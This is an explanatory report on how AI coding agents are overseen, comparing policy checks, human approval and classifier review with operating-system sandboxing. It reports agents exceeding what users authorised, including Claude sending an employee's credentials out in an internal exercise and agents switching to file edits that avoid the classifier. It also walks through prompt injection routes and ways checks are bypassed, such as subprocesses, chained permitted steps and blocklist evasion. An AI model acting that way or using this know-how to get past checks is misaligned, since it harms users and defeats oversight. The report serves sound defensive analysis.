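# What happens when a policy check misses and an AI agent runs without operating-system isolation

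## What stands between an AI agent's command and the computer it runs on?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or call online services. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do this on a developer's own machine. The user asks for a change to a program, and the agent reads the source files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. An agent sometimes proposes a harmful command, perhaps because the user asked for something careless, the model misread the task, or an outsider planted instructions in a file the agent opened. Developers can inspect each action before it runs and refuse the harmful ones, or they can restrict what any running command can reach. Inspection sometimes misses a harmful action, and the damage then depends largely on whether the command's access is also restricted.

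### The path of one command

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model cannot open the file itself, so it produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool ("shell"), a command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file) and the folder in which to run it. A model only proposes a tool call, and another program has to execute it, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains.

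That other program is the harness. It sends the conversation to the model, extracts the tool calls from the replies and runs them. It then adds each command's output to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message to the user instead of another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Before the harness carries out a call, it can submit the call to a policy check, in which a rule, a person or a model decides whether the action may run. Claude Code's rules form three lists, which the program checks in the order deny, ask, allow, according to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the program could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. In OpenAI's Auto-review feature, described on the company's alignment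 blog, a separate Codex agent assesses requests to act outside the usual limits, based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. Rules are much faster than people or models. Microsoft (2026) reports that the rule engine in its open-source toolkit for agents adds less than a tenth of a millisecond of delay for 99% of actions.

If the check allows the call, the harness starts a shell, the program that interprets command lines, and the shell starts `cat`. Like any ordinary program, `cat` has to go through the kernel to read a file. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every request for files, network connections and new processes. Each request is called a system call. The kernel determines whether the process may read the file and returns either the contents or an error. The system call doesn't record that a language model wrote the command, or why.

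### Inherited authority

The Linux kernel decides what a process may do mainly by which user it runs as. Every process has numeric user and group IDs, and the kernel derives the process's permissions from them, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page. A new process gets copies of the IDs of the process that started it. Loading a new program into an existing process changes little. The process keeps its real user ID, and open files stay open by default, according to the manual's *execve(2)* page. The main exception is a program file with a "set-user-ID" mark, which runs with the authority of the file's owner. People mostly use that mark to give a program more authority than its user has, so it doesn't help confine an agent.

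A harness runs with the permissions of the developer who starts it, and so do the shell it opens, the test runner that the shell starts, and the install script inside a package that the test runner needs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* likewise describes coding agents as programs that run command-line tools with the user's permissions. Environment variables, the named values that one program passes to the next, are often passed along too, and on developers' machines they commonly hold passwords and access keys. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, states that whatever the model outputs runs at a single privilege level, the host user's.

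This is nearly the opposite of what security engineers have long recommended. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Printing a README requires permission to read one file, but a `cat` process started in the ordinary way can read every file its user can.

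### Deciding and confining

A policy check determines whether an action starts, and isolation limits what the action can reach once it is running. The operating system or a hypervisor (software that runs simulated computers) enforces those limits regardless of the policy check's result. The restricted environment is called a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation for Codex distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. Each has its own setting, so a user can turn off approvals and keep the sandbox. The "full access" option removes both.

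The difference between a policy check and operating-system isolation matters most when a command starts other commands. If an agent proposes to run a project's test suite, the policy check receives one short, familiar command. The tests may then launch dozens of processes whose behaviour depends on files in the project, including files the agent just wrote. NVIDIA notes that a harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but cannot monitor or control a subprocess once it takes over. Operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor at the boundary between an agent and its host for the same reason, and contrasts it with monitors placed where the harness dispatches tools, which capture only the actions an agent declares.

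Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A policy check mainly reduces the likelihood, while isolation mainly limits the damage by shrinking the blast radius, which is everything a harmful action could read, change, delete or send from where it runs. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that better models and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, but the possible damage keeps growing because people give agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, and such access is now routine. If this pattern is general, total risk may not be falling even though failures are becoming less likely.

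### Prompt injection and policy misses

Much of the worry about harmful commands concerns prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The attack is possible because the user's request, the files the agent has opened and the output of its tools all reach the model in one body of text. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. An attacker can put these instructions in a code repository, a proposed change to a program, the project's recorded history or the reply from an outside tool. Scanning for malware does not help much, since the instructions in a poisoned README are plain text, not malware.

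Malicious instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably one well-disguised request worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. But any check that relies on the user's intent would struggle to catch this kind of attack, because the user supplied the instruction and so nothing about it looked out of place.

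A policy miss is a harmful action that the policy check allowed or never saw. The check can allow one when a tired user clicks "approve" or a reviewing model misjudges a command. Actions that the check never saw are easier to overlook. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran in Claude Code before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a repository's settings file defined a hook, which is a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain moment. Claude Code read that file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

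Other failures can cause the same damage without being misses. If the user has set approvals to "never", no check makes a decision, and the remedy is to change the setting. If a command exploits a kernel bug to break out of its sandbox, the isolation has failed and needs a patch or a stronger boundary. Counting these cases as misses would also distort the miss rate (the share of harmful actions that a policy check lets through), which describes only a check that was running.

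### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might be a hostile user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written on behalf of an expert panel, reported that the commercial systems of the day offered no adequate defence against such a user. An agent under prompt injection fits this description fairly well, because it has a real account, writes programs and may be acting at a stranger's direction. Pirch and colleagues make the comparison explicit and treat the model as an untrusted user.

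Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. You can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, device or program they might use, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells.

The mechanism has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because its answers are worthless if someone can alter it. It must always be invoked. If designers suspend it for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

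Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write data, and the supervisor mostly ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the supervisor as part of the check made the check far too large to verify, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. As evidence that the system was open to tampering, Anderson cited the number of successful break-ins by test teams.

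Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand for constant checking into a general principle called complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown, and designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Their principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should deny access by default and list what it permits. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something that should be blocked and may go unnoticed in normal use.

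### Measuring the two controls against the standard

A policy check inside the agent's own process is not invoked for every action the agent causes. It runs before each tool call but does not monitor the processes that the call starts, and the startup hooks in Claude Code ran before the check could block them. Stored approvals weaken the check further, and NVIDIA advises against keeping them at all because one legitimate approval can enable a later attack.

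Such a check can also be tampered with, because it runs under the same user ID as the commands it judges. Unless something else intervenes, a command that gets past it can rewrite the files that hold the check's rules. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. A reviewing model is also exposed through the text it reads. Experiments on three command-line agents in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) included a model-based monitor that judged text the agent controlled.

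A policy check can be small if it consists of rules. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine for agents that work in a terminal. Its policy is verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and compiled directly into the monitor that runs. A separate component still has to infer what a terminal command will do, and a proof about the policy cannot correct a wrong inference. Models that review an agent's actions offer no comparable guarantee, and *Tether* classes them as probabilistic and themselves open to prompt injection. Microsoft's toolkit can block a forbidden tool call, but according to its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, it does not detect injected instructions that corrupt the agent's reasoning, or a harmful sequence of steps that are each allowed.

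A boundary in the kernel comes much closer to checking every action, because any process that opens a file or a network connection must go through a system call. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a test in which the kernel let a tool process connect to one network destination and refused its attempts to reach any other. It also lists what this restriction leaves open: files written to a shared folder that another process acts on, local communication between processes, and shared memory. Some tools also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation applies Claude Code's sandbox to shell commands and their child processes, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on permission rules. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, but that tools the user adds from outside servers must provide their own protection.

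Tampering is also harder, because a process with an ordinary user's authority cannot rewrite the kernel's rules unless it finds a flaw in the kernel. The weak point is the harness, which runs outside the sandbox and decides which commands run inside it. Unless an administrator has disabled this, Claude Code may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission request, and protection then depends on that approval.

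The kernel fails the last requirement outright. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, so it is much further from complete verification than the system that Anderson rejected. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines partly for this reason, because they give the agent its own kernel. Trust in mature isolation software rests mostly on its long exposure to attack. Across Anthropic's products, standard hypervisors and system-call filters held up, but a network proxy built by the company did not. This is one company's account of its own systems, but the result is what one would expect, since fewer people have tried to break the newer code.

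None of this helps if the sandbox never starts. By default, when a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, which engineers call failing open. Anthropic provides a setting for organisations that require sandboxing, which makes the program fail closed by stopping with an error. Without that setting, a user who overlooks the warning is relying on the policy check alone.

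## Why do policy checks let harmful commands through?

A policy check can miss a harmful command even when every rule in it works as written. This can happen when nobody loaded the rules, when the command ran before the check started, or when the harm came from a series of steps that the rules permit individually. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of packages released on 2 April 2026, is a useful example because its developers publish a detailed list of what it doesn't do.

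### How a rule engine decides

The toolkit's policy engine, Agent OS, runs inside the agent's own application. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit hooks into agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI at points they provide for outside code, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. The engine receives each tool call before it runs, along with resource requests and messages between agents.

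In Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, the application gives the engine a set of named fields that describe the action, such as the tool's name. Each rule has a priority and a condition that compares one field with a value, for example whether the tool's name is `delete_file`. The rule also states whether to allow the action, allow and log it, or refuse it. The engine checks the rules from highest priority to lowest and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it queries any outside policy service that the developer has connected, and if that returns no decision, it applies a default.

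Microsoft points out that the engine's delay of under a tenth of a millisecond covers only evaluating the rules. That is the whole delay for one agent in one process, but a message between agents on a network takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of cryptographic checks and network travel.

The toolkit's list of limitations describes it as application-layer middleware, not kernel or hardware isolation, and recommends containers and network restrictions as a separate layer. The launch post calls Agent OS a kernel for AI agents only by analogy, as does the architecture post *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) when it compares the toolkit's "execution rings" with a processor's privilege levels. The rings were "stubs", or placeholders, until version 3.6.0 in May 2026, according to Microsoft's release notes. That version also added a way to run agents in containers on Microsoft's cloud,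 but there the container provides the isolation, and the engine still only decides whether a call may start.

Version 4.1.0 followed on 9 June 2026 and was still a public preview when *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review for companies considering adopting the toolkit, assessed it. A week before that release, Microsoft (2026) announced a new policy layer, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which closes only some of the gaps below.

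### Missing rules and permissive defaults

The simplest miss on Microsoft's list happens when a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed", yet every action goes through, because the specification requires the engine to allow actions when it has no policy to apply. The engine does refuse an action if it hits an unexpected error while evaluating a rule.

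Other products make the same choice. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a tool without a rule defaults to "Always Allow", although the service fails closed on persistent errors. The reason is probably convenience, since adding an engine that refused everything by default would stop a working agent. But allowing by default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, so a missing rule can easily go unnoticed.

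Developers can reverse the default by using the toolkit's strict mode, which refuses any action that no rule allows. A sample policy in Microsoft's package for .NET programs also sets the default to "deny", and an integration for Strands Agents, another agent framework, refuses any action that no policy matches. Microsoft also provides a command that lists the loaded policies and warns about permissive defaults. Developers can test the engine more directly by proposing a harmless action that the rules should refuse and checking whether the engine refuses it.

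Even a loaded rule may never apply. Under the draft specification, a condition that refers to a missing field counts as not matching, and the engine raises no error. For example, if a rule refuses emails to people outside the company but the application doesn't give the engine the recipient's address, the rule never matches and the engine applies the default. The draft is also inconsistent about outside policy services. Under one part, the engine skips any service that returns an error and applies the default if they all do. Under another, the engine must refuse the action when communication with a service fails. An implementation that followed the first part and had a permissive default could let everything through during an outage.

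ACS is stricter about errors. According to the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, a failure in the ACS engine always produces a refusal. The toolkit's *agt-policies*, the Python package that connects ACS to existing agents, also rejects a configuration whose merged rules would never run. But to preserve the meaning of older policies, the package treats an empty list of allowed tools as no restriction, though a developer might reasonably expect it to allow nothing. By contrast, setting the maximum number of tool calls to zero blocks every call.

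### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose the rules let an agent read a customer database and post messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. Microsoft's list of limitations describes how such an agent could post the customer list to a public channel. The engine allows this because it checks each call separately, and the rules permit both.

This gap is hard to close with more rules of the same kind. The agent may need both tools for a job such as posting a weekly sales summary, so blocking either one would stop it from doing that job. The specification's default limit of ten tool calls per request doesn't help, because the leak takes only two. Developers can search outgoing messages for patterns that look like personal data, but this would catch a list of email addresses more easily than a confidential plan in ordinary prose.

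Credentials can build up in a similar way. An agent may receive an email access token for one task and still hold it during the next, which doesn't involve email. The toolkit doesn't track these tokens or revoke them between tasks, so an attacker who takes over the agent during the second task also gets access to the mailbox.

Microsoft's description of ACS traces the problem to ordinary access rules, which can determine whether a token may post to Slack but not whether posting is still safe after the agent has read a confidential document. ACS therefore lets the application label the data an agent reads, for example as "confidential", and lets the developer give each tool a clearance. Before a tool call, a policy can compare the two and refuse to send confidential data through a tool with only a public clearance. In the database example, this would allow the first step but block the second.

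The ACS engine keeps nothing between calls, so the application must track where the data came from and supply the labels with each call. If nobody labelled the customer database, the policy has nothing to compare. Summaries are also a problem, because the model may rewrite a confidential document in words that no longer resemble the original. An application can handle this by treating everything the agent writes after reading the document as confidential, but that blocks many harmless messages.

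### Approved commands that do something else

According to NVIDIA, attackers often use an approved tool to call a more restricted one, because a harness cannot track what a program does once it is running. For example, a policy might allow the project's test command but forbid a certain network program. If the tests start that program, the policy engine never receives a request for it.

Coding agents routinely write code and run it to see whether it works, and they increasingly write short, single-use scripts. Forbidding test runners and script interpreters would close this gap in the policy check, but agents could then no longer test their own work.

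NVIDIA expects operating-system limits, which also cover these programs, to make lists of forbidden commands redundant. It sees such lists mainly as a backup in case someone misconfigures the sandbox. Version 4.0.0 of Microsoft's toolkit added a scanner for code that runs in subprocesses. A scanner can catch obviously dangerous code, but a program's behavior may also depend on files and network replies that it reads only while running.

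Checks that match the text of a command can also fail because that text can differ from what the shell runs. A June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI found either this gap or no effective guard in ten of eleven open-source agents, as SC Media reported in *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from real projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them did not fully block what they were meant to block.

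### Code that runs before the user has agreed

In all three startup flaws reported to Anthropic, Claude Code processed input from a folder before the user had agreed to trust it. In one case, a hook in a repository's settings file could run even if a developer had copied the repository only to review a proposed change.

Better rules for tool calls would not have stopped the hook, because the hook wasn't a tool call and the model had not proposed it. The fix was to get the user's answer before running the hook. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine as they would treat a request from the internet.

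The fix protects users from files already in the folder when they open it, but the agent can also write such files later. Many agents keep their settings, hooks and lists of permitted commands in the workspace, and NVIDIA warns that hooks often run outside the sandbox. An agent under prompt injection could add a hook that runs the next time a certain event occurs. If that change gets into the shared repository, it can affect everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system or the harness to block every change an agent tries to make to these files, even if the user approves it. Users would have to edit the settings by hand.

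The *agt-policies* package writes its assembled rules outside the project folder, so that a command that can write only to the workspace cannot replace them between loading and use. This depends on something else keeping the command inside the workspace. Without isolation, a process with the user's authority can usually also write to where the rules are stored.

### What fixed rules do well

Policy rules are still useful, and they are much stronger than the written instructions many agents rely on, such as "never delete customer records". Microsoft notes that nothing enforces those instructions. An injected instruction may change what the model requests, but a rule engine outside the model still applies the same rule to the request.

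Rules can also use distinctions that the operating system has no access to. In Microsoft's example, an agent may send email within the company but not to outsiders. The kernel can't distinguish the two kinds of message because both use an encrypted connection to the same mail server, but a rule engine receives the recipient's address as an argument of the tool call. The sample policy in mosiddi's post requires two people to approve any deletion within 30 minutes and limits the agent to 100 calls a minute. A container on a developer's laptop could not express the approval rule or protect a record in a remote database that the agent has permission to delete.

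Policy checks also help auditors. The rules are text files that colleagues can review and compare with earlier versions. The same rules and the same description of an action always produce the same decision, and Microsoft's tests for ACS check that its versions for different programming languages agree. An organisation's top-level prohibitions stay in force even when a project adds its own rules with the same name. The engine logs each decision, which helps investigators work out what an agent tried to do, but they need other evidence to find out whether the action succeeded.

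Policy checks depend on someone writing suitable rules. The toolkit's sample files need review and adjustment before real use, and mosiddi warns that no built-in set of rules is complete. The review *Agent Governance Toolkit* adds that changing a policy means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result. Lawyers and compliance staff, who may know best what the agent should not do, therefore depend on engineers to write the rules.

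### A violation rate of zero

According to the toolkit's README file, as cited in maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, agents with prompt-based safety violated policy in 26.67% of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, and agents under the toolkit did so in 0.00%. The scenarios came from Microsoft's internal evaluation and followed a list of ten risks for AI agents by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, a vendor's blog post, argues that the result should settle whether policy engines are worth the effort.

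The comparison supports the narrower claim that enforcing a rule works better than asking a model to follow it. It is much weaker evidence about the miss rate in real use, partly because a small test can fail to reveal a high miss rate. If a check misses a share *p* of harmful actions, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* randomly chosen harmful actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 15 tests, a check that misses 18% of harmful actions would still produce a clean result about one time in twenty. The same is true of a check that misses 4.9% with 60 tests, or 1% with about 300. A rate of 26.67% could come from 4 violations in 15 tests or 16 in 60, so the size of the test matters a great deal here.

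Even a very large test would not be enough, because that calculation assumes a random sample of the harmful actions that agents will meet. People choose red-team scenarios, in this case to illustrate known risks, and the rules may well address the same risks. A fixed rule also gives the same answer each time, so repeating one scenario a thousand times adds no information about a different one. If the rules miss some kind of action, they miss it every time, so an attacker needs to find it only once.

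Attackers can keep trying different requests to find one that a policy check allows. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the company Gray Swan, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. That benchmark tests a model, not a rule engine. Repeating a refused request to a rule engine achieves nothing, but a different request might get through, and a single-attempt success rate doesn't measure that risk.

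The violation rate also depends on what counts as a violation. If only actions that the rules forbid count, the rate can be zero even with the agent that posts the customer list to Slack, or with an agent whose developer forgot to load the rules. An engine that refused every request would also have a rate of zero, because blocking legitimate actions doesn't count as a violation.

According to the same review, independent testers who examined the toolkit's code published 15 ways to bypass its controls, although they considered the design sound in principle. Microsoft's notes for version 4.0.0, from 1 June 2026, list more than 15 security fixes, including some for ways to bypass authorisation in the engine. A more informative evaluation would draw ordinary actions from the logs of working agents, have people who had not seen the rules write the attacks, and report both the number of cases and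 the share of legitimate actions that the engine refused.

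## How often do human and automated reviewers miss?

Fixed rules miss whatever their writers didn't foresee, so many harnesses have the user or a second language model judge the remaining actions in context. In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of user and model review and made a model the default reviewer in Claude Code for most subscribers.

### People and a model on the same commands

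Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, not in their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

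The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

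The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures may not apply in other settings. The testers weren't risking their own code or passwords, so they may have taken less care than a developer would at work, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. If the prompts came from a short list, the 89% mostly describes auto mode's performance on that list. The comparison also doesn't show how many harmless commands each reviewer refused in reaching its catch rate.

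Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, and the flagged sessions may not represent the rest.

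### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to the August post. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through without reading.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a person who approved everything unread would approve 100%. OpenAI reports that Auto-review, the reviewing agent in Codex, approves around 99% of the actions it examines, and boredom can't explain that. The 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject could even all be harmless commands.

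Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read them. Plans come up less often than prompts to approve commands, and they describe the work in ordinary prose. The 39% isn't a catch rate, though, since people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

The settings people choose are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, and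 so advises against treating a long run of clicks on "allow" as consent to automatic approval.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information; some reports involved both. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran attacks against six coding agents, all using the same model. Turning on automatic approval raised the share of successful attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks, which helps explain why people choose the setting.

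### Why attentive people miss too

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line, without the contents of any script it runs.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) draws on about 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that accessed things outside the task, such as stored cloud credentials. They did worst when a familiar script name concealed the harmful step, approving such commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to leak data or run hostile code.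 A log just above the prompt had displayed the script's contents.

Players also refused safe commands, blocking a routine one to clear old build output 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

The players' miss rate was about 34%, compared with 86% in Anthropic's study, but the players knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands in the game were threats. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones, which is closer to normal work. The commands and participants also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the gap comes from threats being rarer in Anthropic's.

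More approval prompts don't necessarily make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In that model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions, because each extra prompt makes the review of later actions less careful. The result comes from a simulation, not from observing people, but it fits the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

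### How auto mode decides

Auto mode doesn't submit every action to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It then approves most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the working folder unless the files are on a protected list. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

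When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any program. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that they can let a destructive argument through unseen, for example when a rule approves the start of a command but whoever wrote the rule didn't anticipate what follows. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends the narrower shell rules too, which adds some delay.

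The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the project. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the tool output because planted instructions usually arrive that way. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

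A separate scanner checks tool output for planted instructions before the agent reads it, and attaches a warning if it finds any. A planted instruction therefore has to get past the scanner, get the agent to follow it, and lead to an action that the classifier classifies as both safe and in line with the user's request.

As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5%, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some harmful actions that the first had correctly flagged. On a set of real harmful actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% for the first stage alone to 17% for the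 full system.

The user can override many of the classifier's rules, but only by naming the exact action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite a shared branch's history, but directly asking it to force-push that branch does. A few rules hold even when the user asks, including the one against sending code or secrets to an outside destination. That rule matters for attacks like the one in Anthropic's February exercise, in which an employee unknowingly gave Claude an instruction to leak credentials.

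If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. With no user present, the March version stopped, while the current version refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, the action doesn't run.

Asking a person to decide is a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. In one group, a model screened the actions and passed 10 to the participants, including all 7 that overreached. Participants approved 46.1% of those 7. Another group reviewed all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the same 7. Fewer prompts therefore didn't visibly make people more careful, although sessions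 of about 11 minutes can't show much about fatigue over a working day.

A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since one of the 7 actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. The first two groups still approved about 40% and 32% of the other excessive actions.

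### How often auto mode misses

The 17% miss rate in Anthropic's March results represents about nine misses in 52 real cases where Claude had tried to do more than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of which were disguised.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good. These results are from an earlier system that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, and the checks increasingly run on Anthropic's servers.

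Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

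An independent test gave a far worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to project files. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often turned to such edits, which could achieve the same effect. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

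Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Auto mode also changed between April and August. The test shows that a miss rate depends on both the reviewer and the actions reviewed. The same system can do well on "clearly dangerous" commands and badly on commands whose danger depends on what the user meant. The test also shows that improving the classifier can't fix misses among actions that are never sent to it.

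Prompt injection tests can provide little evidence of a reviewer's miss rate when the model itself resists almost every attack. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But with auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode's classifier had very little left to catch. The comparison is more informative for Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

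Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that in a laboratory demonstration, his attack ran harmful code despite auto mode about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

### From a miss rate to expected harm

A miss rate is only one part of the risk. A simple estimate multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = harmful attempts × miss rate × damage per miss

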